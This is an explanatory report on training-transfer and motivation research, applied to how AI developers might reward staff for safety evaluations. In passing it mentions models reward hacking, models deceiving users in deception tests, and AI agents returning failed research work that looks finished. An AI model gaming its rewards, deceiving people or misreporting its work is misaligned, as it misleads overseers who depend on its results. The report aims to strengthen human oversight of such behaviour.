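# Rewarding safety expertise at AI developers: what research on training and motivation predicts about recognition, promotion and pay

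## What transfer of training means for safety work at an AI developer

Companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need staff who can find and reduce dangerous behaviour in those models. Courses can teach part of that skill, but people may not use what they learn at work. Psychologists call applying learned skills on the job "transfer of training". *Transfer of Training*, by Ford, Baldwin and Prasad, describes it as one of the oldest topics in organisational psychology. For an AI developer, the practical question is whether recognition, promotion or pay can improve transfer.

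In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI developer takes a three-day course on evaluating models for deception. She learns how to build a situation in which a model could gain by misleading its user, how to tell a lie from a mistake, and how many runs a result needs. She passes the exercises and rates the course highly. A year later, she has worked on two model releases without running one such evaluation. Nobody forbade it, but the release schedule left no time for it, her manager never asked for it, and she suspected that the promotion committee would look at other things.

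The standard definition of transfer, from Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford's 1988 review of the field, is the degree to which trainees apply on the job the knowledge, skills and attitudes they gained in training. Transfer requires both generalisation, meaning that the skill carries over to situations unlike the classroom exercise, and maintenance, meaning that it persists over time. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer*, a short summary of the research, sets out the same two conditions. For the invented researcher, generalisation would mean evaluating a new and more capable model for which the course had no worked example, and maintenance would mean still doing so at the third release. Maintenance probably fits safety methods less well, because they age quickly. Someone who faithfully repeats last year's deception test on this year's model is still applying the training, but the test may no longer serve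 its purpose.

Estimates of how often training fails to transfer to the job are poor. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) cites a 1982 figure that only 10 per cent of training expenditure transfers. *Toward a Unified Model of Motivation for Training Transfer* (Quesada-Pallarès and Gegenfurtner, 2015) collects other estimates, including one that between 28 and 90 cents of each dollar spent on training is lost. These estimates vary too widely to serve as a base rate, though they all suggest a substantial loss.

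### Baldwin and Ford's model

The 1988 review also included a model that sorts the causes of transfer into three groups: the trainee, the design of the training, and the work environment. In 2011, Grossman and Salas narrowed the model to the factors with the strongest and most consistent evidence. Narrowing it made sense because an earlier review had examined 31 relationships and rated only 17 of them strong or moderate.

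Among trainee characteristics, Grossman and Salas list cognitive ability, self-efficacy (the belief that one can do the task), motivation, and the perceived usefulness of the training. Ability has the best record of the four. But AI developers already hire from a narrow band at the top of that scale, so differences in ability probably explain less there about who uses a safety method. Grossman and Salas cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones) in which self-efficacy predicted performance on simple tasks but not on moderately or highly complex ones. They also cite a separate study in which high confidence went with less effort, perhaps because people already felt ready. Neither study examined transfer directly, but both may be relevant because evaluating a frontier model is complex work and the people doing it are often confident.

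Training design covers realistic practice, demonstrations of both good and bad performance, and exercises in which trainees make errors and learn from them. The course in the example may have included all of these. Its designers may also have had little reason to care what happened afterwards. Baldwin, Ford and Blume point out in *The State of Transfer of Training Research* that trainers have little incentive to work on transfer when they are accountable only for whether a programme is well received.

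The work environment held back the invented researcher. Grossman and Salas include four things in it: the cues and consequences that surround the new skill (the "transfer climate"), support from supervisors and peers, the opportunity to perform, and follow-up after the course. In the model, all three groups of causes affect later use of the skill through learning, and they can also affect it directly. So a full release schedule can keep someone from running an evaluation even if they learned everything the course taught. Rewards are also part of the work environment, as one of the consequences people experience or expect when they use what they know.

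### Who is supposed to learn

Baldwin and colleagues repeat a warning from the psychologist John Campbell, who told researchers in 1971 not to treat trainees as if they had dropped out of some "trainee bin in the sky". Many studies still include almost no information about who took the course. That information matters at an AI developer, because at least two groups could take the same course.

Safety specialists evaluate models, or study how to make them safer, as their main job. They have opportunities to use what they learned in training, and their colleagues expect them to do so. Their difficulty is more with generalisation, which here means judging which method suits a model that nobody has tested before. The researchers and engineers who train and ship models are a larger group, and they have more reasons to let a safety skill lapse. Safety methods are an addition to their main job,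 other people judge their success by capability, speed and reliability, and an evaluation that finds a problem may delay their own release.

The kind of skill also matters. Psychologists call a skill closed if there is one prescribed way to perform it and open if it calls for judgement. In a 2010 meta-analysis that Grossman and Salas summarise, most predictors of transfer were more strongly related to it for open skills. Running a scripted dangerous-capability evaluation is a fairly closed skill, while designing a new one or writing a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use in a given way) is very open. If the pattern holds at AI developers, which is an inference, motivation and support should make more difference to the open work than to scripted evaluations.

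### Wanting to learn, and wanting to use

Early studies of trainees mostly examined whether they could master the material. Noe (1986), in *Trainees' Attributes and Attitudes*, objected that motivation and environment had received little attention. The article introduced the distinction between motivation to learn, which is the wish to master a programme's content, and motivation to transfer, which is the wish to use that content on the job. *The Effects of Voluntary and Mandatory Training Participation* (2025) still defines motivation to transfer in nearly the same words.

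People can be motivated to learn a skill without being motivated to use it, and the reverse. A researcher may find deception in models fascinating, learn everything on offer, and have no plan to test anything. Another may pay little attention in a compulsory course and still want to use the method because she has a release review in a month. *Training Transfer* (2012), guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, lists three circumstances in which trainees are likely to use new skills: they feel confident in them, they recognise the work situations that call for them, and they believe the skills help with problems they actually have. An engineer who thinks of deception as a topic for research papers won't believe the skills help with her own problems, however well she did on the course.

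Being able to use a skill also differs from choosing to use it. An end-of-course exercise shows what people can do when an instructor has set the task and is watching, but an AI developer needs to know what they do in an ordinary week before a release, when nobody has asked. Rewards mainly affect whether people choose to use a skill they already have. They can build a missing skill only slowly, by giving people a reason to learn it.

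Jeffrey Olenick writes in a dissertation on transfer that psychologists know a lot about how people learn and about what correlates with transfer, but very little about how people decide whether to apply new knowledge to situations they have met before. Quesada-Pallarès and Gegenfurtner cite several studies in which the intention to transfer predicted transfer and one in which it did not, and argue that people also need "if-then" plans that tie an action to a specific occasion. For the invented researcher, such a plan might be "if a model enters release review, then I book two days to test it for deception." Baldwin and colleagues mention one early trial in which sales managers who had made such plans scored higher on transfer than those who had not.

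### Expectancy theory

Victor Vroom's expectancy theory, published in 1964, treats the choice to make an effort as something like a calculation. It has three terms. Expectancy (E) is the person's belief that effort will lead to successful performance. Instrumentality (I) is the belief that successful performance will bring a given outcome, such as a promotion. Valence (V) is how much the person wants that outcome, or wants to avoid it. *Expectancy Theory in Employee Performance Management* (2026) gives the formula for motivational force as:

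F = E × Σ(I × V)

The sum includes every outcome the person has in mind. Because the terms are multiplied, if one is near zero, the product is too. The example below uses invented numbers, with valence ranging from −10 to 10, and its only outcome is credit towards promotion for a deception evaluation.

| Situation | E | I | V | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company promises credit, but the researcher doubts the promise | 0.8 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 |
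| Same doubt, but she wants the promotion twice as much | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.4 |
| She half believes the promise | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| She half believes it, but cannot get the computing time | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 |

Making the promise believable adds 1.8, compared with 0.2 for doubling the value of the prize. *Vroom's expectancy theory*, a teaching page from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, concludes that managers must keep their promises of reward and make sure employees know that they do.

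The sum over outcomes matters as much as the product. Suppose the researcher in the third row also sees a 0.6 chance that a good evaluation will delay the release and annoy her team, an outcome she rates at −4. The promotion adds 2.5 to the sum and the bad outcome subtracts 2.4, leaving 0.1. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives a force of 0.08, which is close to zero even though the reward is real and she half believes she will get it.

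*Dimensions of Motivation to Transfer* (Gegenfurtner, 2012) applies the same steps to a trainee, who asks whether using the course content will improve their performance, whether better performance will bring pay, promotion or satisfaction, and whether they care about those rewards. Few people actually calculate this, but the theory assumes that they think about consequences before acting and can estimate the odds. The units of valence are arbitrary, so a force of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another option for the same person. The formula is most useful for finding which term is close to zero.

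### Self-determination theory, and where the two disagree

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that the kind of motivation matters as well as the amount, and that motivation lasts when people feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. The theory distinguishes autonomous motivation, which comes from reasons a person endorses as her own, from controlled motivation, which comes from outside, such as from a bonus, a sanction or a supervisor's wish. Autonomously motivated work doesn't have to be enjoyable. A researcher may find it dull to read four hundred transcripts for signs of deception, yet do it willingly because she thinks it would be irresponsible to release the model otherwise. Gegenfurtner notes that purely intrinsic motivation, doing a thing for its own sake, is rare at work.

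Expectancy theory and self-determination theory agree on much of this. A sense of competence is close to expectancy, and both are reasons to train people properly before rewarding them. The theories can differ on the effect of the reward itself. Suppose the AI developer offers a bonus for every completed deception evaluation. In Vroom's formula, the bonus adds a positive product to the sum while the other outcomes keep their values, so motivation can only rise. In self-determination theory, motivation can also fall, because the researcher may start to see the evaluation as something the company is paying her to do and lose some of her own interest in it (known as crowding out). A defender of expectancy theory can describe this afterwards as a fall in the valence of doing the work for its own sake, but the formula would not have predicted it.

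### Reading correlations and standardised differences

Gegenfurtner covered both theories in one questionnaire, and his results are a convenient introduction to two statistics that most of the evidence about training and rewards depends on. His participants were safety inspectors from industrial organisations who attended five-day courses on subjects such as fire safety and protective clothing, under German accident-insurance rules. Of the 496 who attended, 128 gave usable answers before the course, right after it and three months later.

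A correlation measures how closely two measurements rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Controlled motivation, which here meant expecting a material reward and caring about it, correlated 0.39 with the inspectors' own ratings of how much their work had improved after three months, while autonomous motivation correlated 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that controlled motivation shared about 15 per cent of its variation with rated improvement, and autonomous motivation about 8 per cent. If the scores are bell-shaped, about 63 of every 100 inspectors in the upper half for controlled motivation would also be in the upper half for rated improvement, compared with 50 by chance.

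That seems to support expectancy theory, but Gegenfurtner concluded nearly the opposite, that fostering interest promotes transfer better than external rewards do. In his statistical model, autonomous motivation predicted the intention to use the training, controlled motivation did not, and intention predicted improvement. The raw correlations don't fit his conclusion well. The model allowed motivation to affect improvement only through intention, so it could not detect a direct link between expecting a reward and improving. But almost everyone scored high on autonomous motivation (4.36 out of 5 on average), and a measure that barely varies tends to correlate weakly with anything else. Safety specialists at AI developers may well all score high too.

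A correlation between expecting rewards and improving doesn't show what would happen if an employer changed one of them, because conscientious people might do both. The correlation may also come out too high when the same person supplies both measurements. Gegenfurtner also asked supervisors whether the employee had tried to pass the training content on to them, and the correlations with that answer were 0.00 for controlled motivation and −0.03 for autonomous motivation. This is a weak test, because it was a single yes-or-no question and most supervisors answered yes, but the result isn't reassuring. Meta-analyses often print "corrected" correlations, which estimate what the figure would be if the measurements contained no random error, and these are higher than the raw ones. *Toward an Integrative Theory of Training Motivation* (Colquitt, LePine and Noe, 2000), a meta-analysis, reports a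 corrected correlation of 0.43 between cognitive ability and transfer. It also found that motivation helped to explain training outcomes over and above ability.

A standardised difference, usually Cohen's d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. On a 20-point knowledge test, the inspectors averaged 8.7 before the course, 13.4 right after it and 12.4 three months later. The lasting gain of about 3.7 points is roughly one standard deviation, so d is 1.00, and the average inspector at three months would have outscored about 84 per cent of the group before the course. The drop over the three months after the course gives a d of −0.30. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a d of about 0.4.

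The knowledge gain of d = 1.00 is large, even allowing that the inspectors answered the same questions three times and that Gegenfurtner had no untrained group for comparison. But test scores right after the course correlated only 0.11 with the inspectors' own ratings of their improvement and −0.05 with the supervisors' answers. In a sample of 128, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

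## Choosing the behaviour to reward and finding what prevents it

An employer who had rewarded Gegenfurtner's safety inspectors for their test scores would have been rewarding knowledge that made little visible difference to the job. So designing a reward scheme starts with naming the behaviour the employer wants, in terms concrete enough for a colleague to tell whether it happened. For example, "tested the model for deception before the release review and gave the reviewers the result" is concrete enough, while "takes safety seriously" is too vague.

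An AI developer has four obvious candidates, and the easiest to count are the furthest from safety.

| Behaviour | Ease of measurement | Closeness to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Attending a course | Very easy: the company keeps a register | Distant: people can attend and learn nothing |
| Passing a skills test | Easy, once someone has written a good test | Some way off: people may have the skill and never use it |
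| Using a method in a project | Fairly easy, if the work leaves a record | Closer, but a careless evaluation counts as much as a careful one |
| Using the method well | Hard: another expert has to read the work | Closest |

Research in other workplaces supports this ordering, at least for the first two rows. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (1997), Alliger, Tannenbaum, Bennett and colleagues pooled 34 studies. Transfer, the later use of training at work, correlated 0.07 with how much trainees liked the course, 0.11 with their scores on a knowledge test straight after it, and 0.18 with their demonstration of the skill during training. Crude measures of transfer probably lower all three correlations, but a test score still looks like a poor substitute for use. Similarly, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) found that supermarket cashiers' speed when they knew they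 were being timed was only weakly related to their speed in ordinary weeks.

The difference between using a method and using it well has already mattered at OpenAI. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A scheme that rewarded staff for each completed evaluation would have given them full credit for the ones that missed these failures.

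Judging quality takes up experts' time, and their judgements are of little use unless they tend to agree. It is quicker to look for signs of quality that a reader can check without redoing the work, such as whether the researcher wrote down beforehand which result would count as a failure, whether someone else can rerun the test, and whether the report lists the kinds of deception the test could not have detected. A bad evaluation could still meet all three criteria, but meeting them would take more effort than filling in a form.

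### The same choice in three jobs

Pretraining researchers work on the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and they choose the model's data, design and size. Any dangerous behaviour may appear months later, after other people have trained the model further, so it is almost impossible to trace to one researcher's decisions. But probably few pretraining researchers use safety methods routinely, so even a record of whether they use them would be informative. One workable behaviour to reward is writing a forecast before each large training run that states which dangerous capabilities the model will probably gain and at which points someone will test for them. Colleagues can later compare the forecast with the results, which provides a rough measure of quality with little extra work.

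Reinforcement learning engineers build the tasks on which a model practises and the scoring rules that reinforce success. Models sometimes score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Each new task is therefore an opportunity to use a safety method. A developer could reward engineers for trying to earn the score by cheating, reading a sample of the model's attempts, and recording what needed fixing before a task enters a training run. The developer can check a log to see whether engineers did this, and a second engineer can read one record in ten to judge how well they did it.

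Evaluation specialists use safety methods every day, so counting use would reward them for doing their ordinary work. Only the bottom row of the table separates one specialist from another. It would be better to reward them for building tests that would have caught any failures the evaluations missed, and for withdrawing tests that no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. An expert has to read this work, which is practical because the group is small.

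These targets are inferences from what the jobs involve, and a developer would need to test them. But they suggest that a single company-wide measure would fit at least one of the three jobs badly.

### Finding the obstacle

The next step is to find out why people are not already doing what the company wants. Robert Mager and Peter Pipe, in *Analyzing Performance Problems* (1970), a handbook for managers, suggest asking whether the person could do the task if their life depended on it. If not, they lack the skill or the means. If they could, Mager and Pipe would look at the consequences, particularly whether doing the task properly brings a penalty.

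The likely obstacles at an AI developer are a lack of skill, time, computing resources, support from a manager, a chance to use the method, or a reason to use it. The researcher in the hypothetical case had the skill but lacked at least three of the others. A designer can learn a lot about these obstacles from a dozen interviews. For larger groups, organisational psychologists have a diagnostic questionnaire, the Learning Transfer System Inventory.

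Holton, Bates and Ruona (2000), in *Development of a Generalized Learning Transfer System Inventory*, surveyed 1,616 people who had attended training in a wide range of organisations. They used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to derive 16 scales. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eleven scales concern a particular course and five concern the workplace in general. Two of the general scales are close to terms in Vroom's formula. One covers whether effort to use new skills improves performance, and the other covers whether performance brings outcomes the person values. A 2012 revision by Bates, Holton and Hatala cut the questionnaire to 48 statements.

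Several scales match the obstacles above. "Personal capacity for transfer" covers whether people have the time, energy and mental space to change how they work. "Opportunity to use" combines resources and suitable tasks, so an AI developer would have to ask about computing time separately. One scale covers support from supervisors, and another, "supervisor sanctions", covers their negative responses when someone applies the training.

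The scales for personal outcomes are the most relevant to rewards. "Positive personal outcomes" measures how far people expect to benefit from using what they learned, for instance through a raise, respect or a better chance of advancement. "Negative personal outcomes" measures how far they expect trouble, such as a reprimand, if they do *not* use the training. It does not measure the trouble they expect if they do use it, which may be the larger problem for someone whose evaluation could delay a release. The scales for supervisor sanctions and for resistance in the work group measure part of this. A designer could also add a question about what happened to the last person whose evaluation held up a launch.

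Suppose two teams rarely test for deception, and both average 1.8 on the positive personal outcomes scale (the scores are invented). The first team averages 4.2 on the opportunity to use scale and the second 1.9. Someone who looked only at the outcomes scale would offer both teams the same reward. The first team could respond by testing more, but the second would mostly learn that it had no means of earning the reward.

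The inventory has limits as a guide to rewards. It records perceptions, so a low score on positive outcomes shows that people see no benefit in using the method, but not that a benefit would change what they do. Most of the scales make sense only for people who have taken the course. Members of a team of six may not be frank about their manager, even on an anonymous form.

### Support and opportunity

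In *Training Transfer: An Integrative Literature Review*, Burke and Hutchins (2007) sorted the proposed causes of transfer by the strength of the research behind them. They concluded that support from supervisors and peers matters, and that a lack of opportunity to use a skill is a serious barrier. Grossman and Salas (2011) agreed and added that the opportunity should come soon after the course.

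Managers partly decide who gets the opportunity to use new training. Ford, Quiñones, Sego and colleagues (1992), in *Factors Affecting the Opportunity to Perform Trained Tasks on the Job*, surveyed graduates of a US Air Force technical course and their supervisors four months after the training. The graduates had had quite different opportunities to perform the tasks they had trained for. These differences were associated with the supervisors' attitudes and the support of the work group, as well as with the graduates' own ability and confidence. Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer if a manager under pressure hands each evaluation to the person who did the last one, so that a newly trained researcher never gets to try one.

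The evidence on support is weaker than the reviews suggest. Van der Klink, Gielen and Nauta (2001) found little sign in two studies of bank employees that supervisors' behaviour had an effect. Much of the other research is correlational, and people who are keen to use a new skill may attract more support. Opportunity seems the better place to start, if only because it is easier to verify. It is easy to check whether a request for computing time was approved, but managers can be wrong about how supportive they are.

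### Missing experience

Direct evidence about obstacles inside AI developers comes largely from people who have left. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely". He had also met no one who had kept nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wants AI developers to adopt the layers of redundancy and slow planning used in those industries. Although his former colleagues "try to make good choices", he wrote, AI companies "don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

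This describes a gap in skill, and a bonus would do little to close it. People who already want to be careful but have never seen how an airline investigates a near miss will not work it out because they are offered money. The company would do better to hire people who have done such work and have them work alongside its researchers.

Robinson did mention other obstacles. One was a lack of time, as he wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. He also called for stronger incentives for safety from outside the company, by which he seems to have meant pressure on the employer more than bonuses for staff.

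OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He listed other changes under way: tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that detects problems earlier in training. In Bot Mutiny's account, he did not address the staff's lack of experience.

Robinson's remark is weak evidence about the whole workforce, since it covers only the colleagues he met. It is also unclear how much of the missing experience would carry over to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a few days before the essay, says the company is still building towards safety cases. It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That seems a fair objection to copying a reactor's safety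 case, but it applies less to habits such as investigating near misses or never relying on a single safeguard. Engineers developed those habits partly because they did not fully understand their machines either.

### Matching remedies to obstacles

| Obstacle | A typical sign | Remedy | Would rewarding the researcher help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | She cannot design the evaluation even with a free week | Training, practice on real models, experienced hires | Slowly, by giving her a reason to learn |
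| No time | The evaluation is the first thing to go when the schedule slips | Days set aside in the release plan | Only if she controls her own schedule |
| No computing resources | Her requests wait behind capability work | A reserved allocation | No |
| No support from her manager | Her manager never asks for the result | Making the manager answerable for it | Hardly, though rewarding the manager might |
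| No chance to use the method | The same two people do every evaluation | Rotating assignments, soon after the course | No |
| No reason to bother | She could do it this week and nobody would notice | Recognition, promotion credit, pay or a required review | Yes |

A reward directly addresses only the last of these obstacles. In Vroom's formula, a reward changes instrumentality or valence, but skill, time and computing resources affect expectancy, which a bigger reward does not raise.

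Rewarding people before removing the other obstacles may also be unfair. If only some teams have spare computing time, those teams will get the credit for safety work, and people on the other teams will probably notice that rewards depend mostly on how the company allocates computing time.

### Required reviews

An employer can also motivate a team without offering a reward, by making the behaviour a condition of something the team already wants. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and again before release. In September, OpenAI had written that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

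A requirement's main advantage over a reward is that it can remove several obstacles at once. If a model cannot be released without a deception evaluation, whoever runs the release has to find the days, the computing time and a person able to do it, whereas a researcher offered a bonus has to find them herself. This is an inference about how release managers would behave, and it depends on reviewers being able to block a release.

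There is some evidence that safety concerns can delay or stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. But the people who can refuse a release may also want it to go ahead. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject the advice, and the board committee oversaw the decision.

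Hospitals are a useful comparison because many have made a safety method compulsory. Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 Ontario hospitals after the province required public reporting of checklist use. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that chance could explain. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, and Ontario had less room to improve. Still, one plausible explanation is that many surgical teams completed the checklist without changing much about how they operated.

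An AI developer should expect the same risk. Requiring a review can more or less guarantee that an evaluation exists, but does much less to ensure that it is good. Reviews also take time, which is a reason to require more of them where the danger is greater. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

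Reviews suit behaviour that must happen every time and that people can describe in advance, such as the reinforcement learning engineer's check for cheating or the pretraining researcher's forecast. But nobody can write a rule for noticing a kind of failure that no one has thought of yet, as an evaluation specialist might. If rewards have a distinct use here, it is probably to encourage that sort of work, while reviews set the minimum.

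### When AI agents do the research tasks

AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do part of the work that a safety course teaches. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success rates range from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

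Much of a deception evaluation consists of tasks about that size, such as writing scenarios, running them and sorting the transcripts. If agents can do many of these, lack of time becomes a smaller obstacle. Access to agents may become a larger one, because safety work has to compete for the budget and, by Udinmwen's account, the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

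The researcher's remaining work is mostly at the start and end of the task. First she has to specify what counts as deception in this model, which situations would be likely to prompt it, and what result should stop the release. Afterwards she has to check whether the agent tested what she specified or something easier.

The share of wrong results she relies on depends heavily on how well she checks the work. Suppose she hands over 100 tasks, and the agents complete 46 properly and return the other 54 looking finished. If she accepts all the good work and catches half of the bad, she relies on 73 results, of which 27, or more than a third, are wrong. If she catches nine-tenths of the bad work, about one accepted result in ten is wrong. These figures are rough, because the 46 per cent is an average over research tasks in general and some failures will be obvious. The real numbers for safety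 evaluations could be better or worse.

People are not naturally good at this kind of checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments, many in simulated aviation, in which people supervised automated systems. People who had other tasks often missed the system's errors. Both experts and novices missed them, and simple practice did not fix the problem. A researcher who supervises a dozen AI agents while doing other work is in much the same position.

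The number of evaluations someone has completed is now an even worse target for rewards, because agents can produce dozens of them. Specification and checking are harder to see, but at least checking can be measured. A colleague can plant known failures, say five lies in a batch of two hundred transcripts, and record how many the researcher finds after the agent has marked the batch clean.

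## Estimating how much motivation can change

A reward may give a researcher a reason to specify an evaluation carefully and to check what an AI agent returns. How much her work improves depends on how much the reward raises her motivation and how much the added motivation changes what she does. Psychologists have pooled hundreds of studies on how motivation affects what people do, but they know much less about how rewards affect motivation. The pooled studies cover other kinds of work, so their averages are only a starting point for an AI developer.

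### Motivation among the causes of transfer

Colquitt, LePine and Noe's 2000 meta-analysis covered two decades of research. Besides the correlation of 0.43 between cognitive ability and transfer, it found a corrected correlation of 0.37 between transfer and the climate at work, as Grossman and Salas report. It also examined what predicts motivation. Employers can hardly change some of the predictors, such as age, anxiety and conscientiousness. They have more influence over others, including people's confidence, job involvement and the value they place on the results of training.

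More motivation did not always go with more transfer. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management*, a review chapter for teachers of writing, reports a result from the same meta-analysis in which people who believed they controlled events tended to be more motivated, but people who attributed events to luck or other outside forces learned and transferred more. This may be a quirk of the studies, but it is a reason not to treat motivation as a measure of whether people use their training.

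Ten years later, *Transfer of Training: A Meta-Analytic Review* (Blume et al., 2010) pooled 89 studies of trainees' characteristics, the work environment and training interventions. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of transfer. Transfer also correlated positively with motivation and with support from supervisors (0.31) and peers (0.14). At face value, supervisor support shares about 10 per cent of its variation with transfer, and peer support about 2 per cent. But Blume and colleagues warned that both correlations came from small samples.

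Gegenfurtner (2011), in *Motivation and transfer in professional training*, used 148 studies to examine when motivation matters more, comparing types of knowledge, teaching styles and ways of assessing transfer. QIC-WD, citing this work among others, links transfer to courses in which people practise, discuss and reflect, and to content that teaches facts or ways to manage one's own learning. Much of a course on testing models for deception would teach people to carry out a procedure, which is neither kind of content.

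### Which motivation, and which transfer

The best type of motivation to measure in a staff survey may depend on what the developer wants to predict. Bauer, Orvis, Ely and colleagues (2016), in *Re-examination of Motivation in Learning Contexts*, compared five types across 136 samples and 25,012 trainees: intrinsic motivation, motivation to learn, motivation to transfer, expectancy motivation (roughly, the beliefs in Vroom's formula) and task value (how much the trainee values the task). All five were more strongly related to trainees' reactions to the training than to their knowledge, their initial skill or their later use of the training. Bauer and colleagues recommend using motivation to learn to predict reactions, knowledge and initial skill, and motivation to transfer to predict what people do back at work.

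Motivation to use a skill can predict its use much better than motivation to learn it. In Chiaburu and Lindsay's (2008) survey of employees at a large American service organisation, summarised by Grossman and Salas, motivation to transfer correlated 0.43 with transfer, and motivation to learn only 0.07. The two kinds of motivation correlated 0.26. If wanting to learn affected use only by making people want to use the skill, its correlation with transfer would be about 0.26 × 0.43, or 0.11, which is close to the observed 0.07. An AI developer that only made its safety course more appealing would probably see little extra use of the skills it teaches.

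How well motivation predicts transfer also depends on how transfer is measured. QIC-WD uses the distinction that Huang, Blume, Ford and colleagues (2015) draw between maximum transfer, which people show when asked to demonstrate what they learned, and typical transfer, which they show unprompted over a longer period. Across 144 papers, Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Ability, knowledge and skill were the better predictors of maximum transfer, while motivation, confidence, conscientiousness and support at work were the better predictors of typical transfer.

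The weak correlation could be partly chance, because it came from a few small studies. But the difference in predictors makes sense, and it is good news for anyone designing rewards, because studies that test trainees on request probably understate how much motivation matters in an ordinary week.

### From a correlation to a forecast

For a rough forecast, 0.23 is a reasonable working value for the correlation between motivation and transfer. It lies between two estimates from *Voluntary or mandatory training participation as a moderator* (Gegenfurtner, Könings and colleagues, 2016), which found that the wish to develop competence correlated 0.18 with transfer before correction for measurement and sampling error, and 0.30 after it.

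Suppose for now that the whole correlation is causal. Raising motivation by one standard deviation then raises transfer by 0.23 standard deviations, and raising it by half as much raises transfer by 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115. On a bell-shaped distribution, the half-deviation increase in motivation moves an average trainee from the 50th percentile of transfer to about the 55th. Other correlations give different estimates, but none is large.

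| Correlation with transfer | Source of the figure | Average trainee's new percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Motivation to learn, Chiaburu and Lindsay | 51st |
| 0.18 | Wish to develop competence, uncorrected, Gegenfurtner and colleagues | 54th |
| 0.23 | Working value | 55th |
| 0.30 | Wish to develop competence, corrected, Gegenfurtner and colleagues | 56th |
| 0.43 | Motivation to transfer, Chiaburu and Lindsay | 59th |

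A developer would care more about how many people use the method. Suppose that 30 in every 100 researchers now test for deception before a release, and that these are the people who score above some threshold on the transfer scale. If a scheme raises everyone's motivation by half a standard deviation, the number rises to about 34. Four more people testing might justify a cheap scheme, especially if one of them catches a serious problem, but would be a poor return on a large bonus for everyone.

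Some groups may also already be too motivated to gain another half a standard deviation. If safety specialists at AI developers are as motivated as the safety inspectors in Gegenfurtner's study were, most of the room for improvement is among the researchers and engineers who train and ship models.

### Why the forecast may be too high

In many of these studies, the same person reports both how motivated they are and how much they use the training. QIC-WD describes self-report surveys as the most common way to measure transfer. Blume and colleagues found that correlations were consistently higher when both answers came from the same person on the same occasion. Someone who likes to appear conscientious, or who is in a good mood, will tend to give high ratings for both.

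The inflation could be serious. Suppose that a fifth (an invented figure) of the variation in each set of answers comes from a general tendency to answer favourably. The two sets of answers would then correlate 0.20 even if motivation and use were unrelated, and a true correlation of only 0.04 would raise the total to 0.23. The safety inspectors' results are consistent with such inflation, since their motivation correlated with their own ratings of improvement but not with their supervisors' answers. Baldwin and colleagues have also observed in courses they have taught that trainees expect to transfer much more than they actually do.

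Most of the studies are also correlational, so something else may raise both motivation and use. A supportive manager is an obvious candidate. Take the 0.31 that Blume and colleagues found between supervisors' support and transfer, keep 0.23 for motivation and transfer, and suppose that support and motivation correlate 0.40, another invented figure. Among people whose managers are equally supportive, the effect of motivation is then:

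(0.23 − 0.31 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.13

This cuts the forecast gain roughly in half, to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The influence could also go in the opposite direction, since a researcher who has used a deception test to find a real problem may well want to run more of them.

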